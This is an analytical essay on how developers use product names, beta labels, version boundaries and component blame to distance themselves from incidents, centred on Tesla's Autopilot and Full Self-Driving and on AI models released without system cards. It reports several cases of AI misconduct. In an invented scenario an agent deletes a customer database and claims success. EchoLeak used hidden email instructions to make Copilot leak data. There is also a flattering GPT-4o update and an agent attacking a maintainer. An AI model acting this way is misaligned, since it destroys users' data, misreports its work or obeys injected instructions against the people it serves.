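# How Product Names and Version Boundaries Let Developers Disown Incidents

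## How names, versions and components decide who owns an incident

An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which a system's operation led to harm or allegedly did so. After an incident involving software, a car or an AI system, somebody has to decide which product, version and part it belongs to. Regulators, courts and journalists all have a say, but the developer often speaks first and usually knows most, since it holds the logs and design documents. The developer's answer affects what engineers repair, whether an authority hears of the event, and who bears the loss.

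In an invented case, a wholesaler of dental supplies pays for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software. An employee asks it to merge duplicate entries in the customer database. The agent writes and runs a command that deletes the whole customer table, with its forty thousand records, then reports that the duplicates are gone. The newest backup is five weeks old. One company trained the AI model inside the agent, and another built the agent around that model and sells the agent under its own name. Both companies are developers, because each built a model or a product. The wholesaler is the deployer, because it put the system into use.

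By the end of the week, people are giving four explanations. The first is that the model chose the action. The model is the trained AI network without the software around it, and it produced a deletion command when it could have produced a different one. The second is that the scaffold allowed the deletion. The scaffold is everything the second company put around the model: tools, memory, permissions, filters, connecting code, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before any user writes. Nothing in the scaffold blocked a destructive command or prompted the employee to confirm it. The third is that the employee granted the access by pasting in an administrator's password when a more limited account would have been enough. The fourth is that the feature was in beta. "Beta" is a release label, like "preview", "experimental" or "supervised", that states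 a product's maturity or the conditions for using it.

All four accounts can be true. A better model, a confirmation step or a weaker password would each probably have saved the records, and a customer who took the word "beta" seriously would have tried the agent on a copy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat this as the usual situation. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and describe an agent incident as a chain of causes. Some of the causes are system factors, which come from training and design and include the system prompt and the scaffold. Others are contextual, such as the task, the information available, or "excessive tool access", which covers the administrator's password. Closest to the event are what they call cognitive errors, visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. (The term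 is only a way of sorting behaviour; they do not assume a human-like mind.)

One real example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions to an inbox that Copilot read, and make Copilot reveal confidential data. The scaffold did not filter out the instructions, and the model either failed to tell them apart from a trusted request or recognised them and complied anyway. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the public advisories leave out the logs and the details of Microsoft's defences.

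Suppose the second company had rewritten the system prompt two days before the deletion but left the product's name and version number unchanged. Whether the agent that deleted the records was the one the company tested in the spring depends on the version boundary, the point at which a change counts as a new version and so triggers testing, documentation or reporting. The agent that ran that day was a particular configuration of model, scaffold, settings and permissions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the model became excessively flattering while keeping its name. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

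For this reason, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to state the exact model and system version, and want developers to log changes to the scaffold as well as the model. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, a guide to a public archive of reports about harm involving AI, Atherton and McGregor (2026) similarly warn researchers that a product can change a great deal over four years under one brand name.

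### Cause, reporting and payment

Public statements about an incident tend to conflate what caused it, who must report it, and who pays. Suppose the second company announces that "the underlying model generated an incorrect command, and our platform operated as designed". Many readers will conclude that the platform had no incident and that its maker has nothing to report, but neither conclusion follows from the statement, even though all of it may be accurate.

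A duty to report depends on a reporting trigger, the facts that, once known, oblige someone to file. Rule-makers can write a trigger that requires no finding of fault at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses an effects-based definition, under which an incident is an event that caused real-world harm or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. To decide whether a system is implicated, Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause, and a listing does not establish a defect or unlawful conduct. On that test the lost records are an incident involving the agent whichever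 of the four accounts one prefers. (The laws in California, New York and the EU are narrower, and limit the duty to particular grave events.)

Cause still matters to reporting, since most definitions of an incident require some causal connection to the AI. But that is a much lower bar than being the main cause, and the company's statement denies only that the AI was the main cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several reporting frameworks on this point. Under the OECD's framework, the reporter states whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The European Commission's template requires only the likely cause at first and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. Under a staged scheme like this, a company that waits until everyone agrees whose component failed will file its first report too late.

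Who pays is a separate question, which contracts, courts and insurers decide. The wholesaler may have suffered a reportable incident even if it signed away its claims, and the second company may refund it out of goodwill while owing nothing. The model cannot file the report or pay the bill. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems generally, arguing that nobody can sue or punish them in any meaningful sense. It examines an incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, attacked a software project's maintainer, who had rejected its proposed code. The agent was the only identifiable actor, and its operator remained unknown.

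More often, too many parties could be held responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where poor records let each participant plausibly blame another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, with the regulated user remaining primarily responsible. In the invented case, this would make the second company responsible for the missing confirmation step and the wholesaler largely responsible for the use of an administrator's password, at least if the set-up instructions had warned against it.

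### Four ways to move an incident

A developer that wants to distance itself from an incident can call the product unfinished, rename or redefine the feature, or blame another component or the user. Each of these moves also has an honest use, and one sentence in a press release may both serve that use and distance the developer from the incident.

Developers issue beta releases because earlier testing misses problems, and a small group of forewarned users can find some of them with little harm. That justification weakens as the group grows. When Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, Tay began posting racist and antisemitic messages within 24 hours. A Microsoft vice-president afterwards described Twitter as the logical place to engage with a massive group of users. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) object that most people accept the need to learn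 from a wider circle of users, and that the statement relied on this agreement to introduce the much more contentious claim that the next group should be "massive". Calling a product a beta can also draw criticism to its developer. After a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a parked police car, journalists asked why Tesla was free to supply a system that it admitted was a beta.

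Product names are sometimes wrong, and correcting them is then a safety measure. If the second company adds an approval step and starts calling its agent an "assisted clean-up tool", customers may better understand what they are buying. But when somebody later counts incidents by product name, the deletion will be listed under a product that nobody sells any more. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to record a system as an agent only on evidence of consequential, multi-step action through tools or delegated authority, whatever its maker calls it. Merging or renaming entries in their own database can also change the totals without any new incident having occurred.

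Engineers trace faults to components because they have to repair specific parts of an agent. The model's misreading of the task and the missing confirmation step, for example, need separate repairs. Ezell and colleagues accept that the line between system and context can blur, and advise analysts to put a factor wherever it best helps them find a remedy. This division becomes a problem when people also use it to limit their responsibility. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites 2023 interviews with engineers by Widder and Nafus, which suggest that people in a modular supply chain take responsibility only for the components they directly control. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that some risks arise from the way components interact, so every company in the chain may truthfully report no fault in its own part even though the records were deleted. Companies can point to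 a supplier in the same way. When Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said that an outside company had licensed the articles to it and had given assurances that humans wrote them.

Users do make mistakes, and a wholesaler that is never told about the password will give it to the next agent too. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 public disputes over AI systems. They list blaming human operators among the ways organisations defend a system, and concede that such attributions "may sometimes be valid". In one of their cases, a faulty face-recognition match in Detroit led to a false accusation against a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work", which may well be right, but the match was still wrong. Pi and colleagues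 connect the pattern to what Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone, in which frontline workers with little control over a system take blame that its designers and deployers should share.

A good check on such a claim is whether it addresses the complaint. Richards and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the advertised figure.

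Blaming parts and people is an old habit in computing. Nguyen and colleagues trace four barriers to accountability back to a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum: responsibility spread over many hands, harm written off as a bug, scapegoating, and ownership without liability. Labels and names work a little differently because they change how the failed system is described, sometimes before it fails, and so can settle where an incident belongs without an accusation.

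### Responses in the AI Incident Database

It is hard to measure how often companies do any of this. Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Most of the material comes from the press. In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer, and by the time of the study they had tagged 163 reports, belonging to 48 incidents. The researchers found that only five of the 163 met the database's definition of an official response. (The paper once gives the total as 64, but its figure of 97% failing the definition fits 163.) The rest recorded reactions from victims, legislators and other outsiders, or remarks that journalists and regulators had obtained from the company. In those remarks, companies often blamed a third party or the user.

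Richards and colleagues did not find more responses to incidents where the responsible organisation was known. A single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response (sixteen of 48). Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, were 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. This comparison is weak because the numbers are small and because, where nobody knows the responsible party, the tagged responses come from other people, so the tag measures public outcry. The figures support only the more modest finding that knowing who built and ran a system does not by itself produce a substantive answer.

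The researchers found no response from large technology companies to incidents in which another business had deployed their language models. In similar incidents where one company had both built and run the chatbot, as Microsoft did with Tay and Google with Gemini, the company did respond. The researchers suggest that the move to third-party deployment may have made large developers less accountable for their models, though a handful of incidents cannot establish that.

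Richards and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. The press favours surprising or controversial events and some groups of victims over others. Only a small fraction of reported incidents reaches the database, nearly all of it is in English, and a few prolific submitters supply much of it. They therefore make no claim about AI incidents in general. A missing tag is also poor evidence that a company didn't respond, since it may have replied somewhere that no editor looked.

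Open denial looks rare in a larger count. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three incident collections, including the AI Incident Database, and used a language model to classify the responses reported in 6,893 of them. Depending on the collection, 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified records included denial or avoidance, while 30% to 43% included an investigation. They think these figures probably underestimate denial, because silence and delay are seldom reported. Each classification also relies on a single article, usually the first one linked, and a company may not explain itself fully until weeks later. Their definition of denial also excludes organisations that dispute technical claims but still make corrections, so a company that added a confirmation step to its agent and blamed the model in the same announcement would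 probably not be counted.

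## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving names

Tesla has sold driver-assistance software as Autopilot since 2014 and under some version of the name Full Self-Driving since 2016. It tells regulators that a human must supervise the software at all times. Because of this classification, Tesla did not have to file reports in California that other companies did. The names may also encourage the inattention that Tesla cites after a crash.

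### The SAE levels

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard. At Level 0 the driver does everything, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both while a human watches the road throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving within its limits, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over, but a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without one. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

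The levels describe who is responsible for which part of the driving, so a car can stop at red lights, turn left and follow a route across a city and still be at Level 2 if the driver has to catch its mistakes. The level depends largely on who is responsible for what J3016 calls object and event detection and response, which means noticing things on the road and reacting to them. If the system cannot be relied on to do this, a human has to.

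### What changed with each name

Autopilot in a 2019 Tesla consisted of adaptive cruise control, collision warnings and help staying in the centre of the lane, according to *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a statement by the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla in court.

In 2016 Tesla added a more expensive option, Full Self-Driving Capability. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that Tesla's lawyers later said "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future updates. By 2021 the package included automatic lane changes, parking, and a function for stopping at traffic lights and stop signs, according to The Car Guide's *Tesla Admits Full Self-Driving is Just Level-2 Autonomy*. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the whole package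 was Level 2.

FSD Beta, which Tesla began sending to a small group in October 2020, substantially changed the software by letting cars steer themselves along city streets and through intersections. Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2* noted that the feature's formal name was the more modest "Autosteer on City Streets". About 200 people had the beta by that December, 54 of them from outside the company.

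In spring 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the name of Full Self-Driving. Stumpf (2024), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*, reported that the new name arrived with a software release that many users praised, and that Tesla was giving owners of compatible cars a free month's trial. The software was improving and reaching far more people, but its level of automation had not changed, and the release notes still warned drivers that the feature "does not make your vehicle autonomous". The new label describes the driver's duty instead of the state of the product.

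In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada, and in February it replaced the $8,000 purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. In October it began using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla made the change to win approval there. Tesla's American website kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to TMTPost's *特斯拉弃用“自动驾驶”命名，以争取欧洲监管批准*. Anyone comparing incidents in Germany and Texas now has to know that the two names refer to the same product.

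### Tesla's letters to the California DMV

California defines an autonomous vehicle as one with Level 3, 4 or 5 technology that can drive without a human's active control or monitoring. The DMV does not regulate Level 2 systems, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. Companies need a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. They must also disclose every crash on those roads, even those under manual control, and the state publishes the reports, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). The state also publishes data on disengagements, when the system switches off or a human takes over. GovTech reported that more than 50 developers were following these rules.

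When FSD Beta appeared, the DMV wanted to know whether Tesla was testing an autonomous vehicle without a permit. Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, replied in November 2020 that the feature was Level 2. He listed things it could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris and bad weather, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Miguel Acosta, head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, then asked which of these limits would remain when the feature was released to the general public.

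Williams replied in December that Tesla expected the feature to stay "largely unchanged", as quoted in EV Pulse's *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" City Streets function*. Tesla did not expect any improvement to make the system responsible for the whole driving task, so the final release "will continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature". Tesla would develop any features at Level 3 or above separately and get the necessary permits before releasing them.

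Many readers took the letter as an admission that Full Self-Driving would never live up to its name. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* offers a more favourable reading, in which the promise covered one feature and Tesla could later add another that took over responsibility for driving. The letter would then not contradict Tesla's public plans, though the article also describes Tesla as "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated".

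A memo about a March 2021 call, released in California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021), adds to the evidence that Tesla's public and private accounts differed. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had been saying that the cars might reach Level 5 by the end of the year. According to the memo, DMV officials asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, about this claim, and Acosta wrote that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ". Moore's team would need one or two million miles between driver interventions to move to higher levels. Tesla said that it was "firmly in L2" and that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement.

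By then 824 vehicles in 37 states, 753 of them with Tesla employees, had driven more than 153,000 miles using the feature. Tesla was recording each failure and deactivation, which Moore called "disengagements", the state's term. Engineers labelled the video and used it to improve the software. Tesla was therefore collecting for its own purposes much of the kind of information that permit holders had to submit for publication.

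The Level 2 label had independent support at the time. The DMV tried FSD Beta itself, consulted experts at UC Berkeley and found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". DMV director Steve Gordon described these checks in a letter, as reported in techyes.pages.dev's *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, nevertheless argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that the DMV was asking the wrong question. He separates a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will do. He agreed that FSD was functionally driver assistance, but pointed out that every unfinished automated driving system needs a human supervisor and that California wrote its testing rules for such systems. If needing supervision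 made a system Level 2, those rules would cover nothing. Later versions of J3016 contain a similar warning against classifying a feature as driver assistance just because testers have to supervise it, although the version cited in California's regulations does not.

The dispute therefore depends on what Tesla was trying to build. If City Streets was designed to always need a driver, as the December letter implied, Tesla had a good case for staying outside the testing rules. If it was an early version of a car that drives itself, Smith has the better argument, and he cites both the name and the word "Beta" as evidence that it was. Tesla in effect gave the DMV and its customers different accounts of its aims. Its description of what the software could do in 2020 seems accurate, but that alone does not settle whether customers were testing an unfinished automated driving system.

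The DMV accepted Tesla's position, then said in January 2022 that it was revisiting the decision after pressure from a state senator, as Electrek reported. One crash shows what was at stake. In November 2021 a Tesla with FSD Beta steered into another vehicle in Southern California, according to a complaint to the federal car-safety regulator that GovTech describes. Nobody was hurt. Had Tesla been testing under a state permit, it would have had to file a public crash report. (The federal crash-reporting order, which does reach Level 2 systems, is a separate duty.)

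### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring organisation, tested how much the way a driver-assistance system is presented affects drivers (Morris, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Ninety drivers were to try a car with such a system. Researchers told half of them that it was called "AutonoDrive" and stressed how it would lighten their workload. They told the others that it was called "DriveAssist" and that they had to monitor it. Researchers also gave both groups an accurate description of what the system could do.

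In a survey before the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group also said they were more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. Everyone then drove with the same system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, without learning its real name. Drivers in the AutonoDrive group spent 30% more time with their hands off the wheel. They were also much more likely to need more than five seconds to respond when the car alerted them to take control.

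The slow responses are the more worrying result, because Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free use on suitable roads. At 62 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds. However, the researchers changed the introduction along with the name, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the name alone. This may not matter much for judging a company's marketing, since customers also see a product's name together with its advertising.

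The findings matter when a company blames a crash on driver inattention. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds has done something wrong, but if a developer's choice of words makes such lapses more frequent, the words also contribute to some of the resulting crashes. An incident report that records only "driver inattention" omits the factor the developer could change. It is usually impossible to prove that a different name would have kept the driver's eyes on the road in a particular crash. This is one reason the argument over Tesla's names has moved to false-advertising law, which does not require a crash.

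### The DMV's ruling on the names

The DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021 and filed accusations against the company's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. The DMV objected to both names and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed a decision that November.

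The judge found the use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and unlawful, and ordered 30-day suspensions of Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences. On 16 December the DMV adopted those findings but reduced the penalties (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension so that Tesla could keep building cars. It also gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "autopilot", after which the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

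On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its manufacturer and dealer licences. Tesla could still use "Full Self-Driving" with the qualifier "(Supervised)". The case concerned only advertising. The DMV did not reclassify the software or require Tesla to report more crashes, and its finding that the marketing was misleading depended on the cars not being autonomous, as Tesla had told it in 2020.

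Tesla's main defence was that it states the driver's duty plainly. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to numerous disclosures that the features require active supervision. This defence has considerable merit. Tesla bluntly warned early users of FSD Beta that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Since 2024 the product's name has been "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and a buyer who reads it cannot reasonably claim not to have been told about the need for supervision.

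The judge was not persuaded, at least about the older names. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, the ruling called the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The AAA Foundation's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, since the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system despite getting an accurate description of it. But that group did not get Tesla's emphatic instruction to monitor the system. A fairer test of Tesla's argument would compare "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and "Tesla Assisted Driving" with identical warnings.

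Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had allowed them, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Any delay by the DMV may affect how fair it is to punish Tesla, but drivers can't learn what the car can do from the DMV's failure to object.

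In February 2026, days before the DMV confirmed Tesla's compliance, the company sued in a Los Angeles court to overturn the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argued, among other things, that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars were safe without a human at the wheel. Electrek replies that a poll by Tesla's own expert found that the names had left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. A company facing a suspension can sensibly comply and then sue, though Electrek treats this as contradictory.

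### Benavides v. Tesla

By then a jury had considered how to divide responsibility for a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives these facts.

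McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted, and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla has said its technology had nothing to do with the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued, among other things, that Tesla's choice of the word "Autopilot" showed its willingness to mislead people (Fortune, 2025).

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

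This verdict supports the view that a driver and a developer can share responsibility for one crash. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, as Tesla's supporters stress, but the driver's admitted negligence did not clear the company. The verdict is weak evidence that the name "Autopilot" caused the crash, because the jury also heard claims about the technology, and Tesla's single percentage of fault does not show how much the name mattered.

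Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) to what it sees as a new duty to adopt non-standard car features, and lists the appeal as pending. The court does not appear to have ruled since, so the award could still be reduced or thrown out.

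Outside investigations sometimes support the explanation that the driver was responsible for a crash. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board reported on a Model 3 that had crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. It found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding is much more useful than a company's general reminder that drivers are responsible, because it identifies what the driver did and how the system responded.

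### The buyers' class action

In a California lawsuit, Tesla customers say they paid for self-driving software that does not work. Their case relies mainly on Tesla's statement that cars sold from October 2016 onwards had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let them sue together as classes. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes her reasoning that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on such a package would review Tesla's description first. Customers could also order directly through the website where Tesla made the claim.

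On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order. Three judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had seen the statement, so a court would have to ask what each buyer had read. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). For now, thousands of buyers cannot pursue their claims jointly, and many will not think an individual lawsuit worth the trouble.

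The ruling reveals little about the names themselves, because every buyer of Full Self-Driving presumably saw those words, whereas some may never have read the sentence about hardware. It does show that a regulator and a group of customers can have to prove different things about the same marketing. The DMV could act against the advertising itself, without establishing what each buyer had seen before paying.

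### NHTSA investigation PE25012

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, investigated the "Beta" and "Supervised" versions of Full Self-Driving together, so the change of name did not divide its evidence. On 7 October 2025 it opened an investigation into reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, chiefly by running red lights and entering opposing lanes. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), defined the population as all Teslas equipped with "FSD (Supervised)" or "FSD (Beta)", an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles.

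If the agency had defined the product by its current name, its investigation would have excluded an incident from early 2024, even if the same fault was still present a year later. The agency initially counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most came from vehicle owners' complaints, and the agency had not yet established what happened in each.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that December, defines the "subject system" even more broadly, as every version of Full Self-Driving under any earlier trade name, together with the hardware, software and data that contribute to its operation. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the federal crash-reporting order and four media reports. For each incident, it asked Tesla for the versions of the car's software, Full Self-Driving and the map data.

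NHTSA's broad definition puts every incident in one record, and the version numbers it requested let engineers sort those incidents by the software that was running. Investigators can then see whether a particular update reduced red-light violations, which they couldn't tell from the product name alone. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every relevant modification and the reason for it, and to say whether it planned a recall and, if not, why.

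NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car "remains fully responsible at all times" for driving it, but it is examining whether the software's unexpected actions prevent drivers from supervising it as Tesla requires. Some of the reports describe a car moving into an opposing lane with little notice or chance to intervene. For each crash, Tesla had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately, and to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The assessment and timeline are a better basis for blaming a driver than the label on the software. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which was evidence of a repeatable problem. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action to address it.

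NHTSA files Tesla's driverless taxis separately from Full Self-Driving. In October 2026 it opened a review of a petition alleging that about 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes those cars as using an automated driving system. This fits Tesla's promise in 2020 to develop its autonomous features separately, and some of the cars have no steering wheel or pedals that would let a passenger intervene. But NHTSA does not say in the summary how much software the Robotaxis share with Full Self-Driving. If they share a good deal, a fault found in one product could matter for the other.

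PE25012 began as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which NHTSA decides whether a possible defect needs deeper study. Reuters reported that in January 2026 the agency gave Tesla five more weeks, until 23 February, to answer the December information request. There has been no sign since then of a recall from the investigation, an upgrade to an engineering analysis or a closure.

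## AI models released as experimental or as not frontier

NHTSA could order Tesla to identify the software behind each reported crash. But people investigating harm from a chatbot or coding agent usually have to start with what the developer has published, mainly a model card or system card. Developers write one for a model's release to explain what the model is for, how they tested it and what they found. A system card usually also covers the safeguards around the model, though companies use both terms loosely.

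OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a good example of what a system card can offer after an incident. The model it covers writes code and can run commands on a user's computer, and OpenAI warned that an instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide an operation that destroys data. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits, so it trained the new model to leave those edits alone and built a test to check whether the training had worked.

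If this model had deleted the dental wholesaler's forty thousand records, investigators could have seen from its card that OpenAI knew about this kind of failure and had tried to prevent it. Without a card, a developer can call the deletion unforeseeable and outsiders cannot check. A developer that tested thoroughly is also worse off without one, because its only evidence is what it says afterwards. A card is still the developer's own account, but it was written before there was an incident to explain.

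In spring 2025 Google and OpenAI between them released two models and one major update without a current record of this kind.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". Despite the tentative name, Google called Gemini 2.5 "our most intelligent model" in its announcement and said the experimental release was state-of-the-art on many benchmarks, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*. Many users reported that it was the first model to solve some of their practical problems. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, complained that the announcement did not mention safety.

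Google released Gemini 2.5 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google's reason was that it generally publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

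Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. By then the model's label had changed from "Experimental" to "Preview". Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" in Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

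In August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that the company was keeping its public commitments. The model may well have undergone those checks, but the critics wanted to read the results, and unpublished results don't help someone who is trying to understand an incident.

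Google's practice makes some sense for a long technical report, since a company may not want to write one about a model it will soon change. That reason is weaker for a short model card. Google published the card while the model was still a preview, so the model's unfinished state cannot have caused the delay. Anyone harmed in the first three weeks would have found little on the public record beyond the word "experimental" and a set of benchmark scores.

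### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, also without a system card. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and would therefore not get a separate one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). GPT-4.1 still beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

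Members of the public had been using GPT-4.1 for two weeks before its launch, as a preview codenamed Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI let the codename slip during its launch broadcast and that OpenRouter then confirmed it. Anyone who recorded an incident in those two weeks would have filed it under a name that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged as its own.

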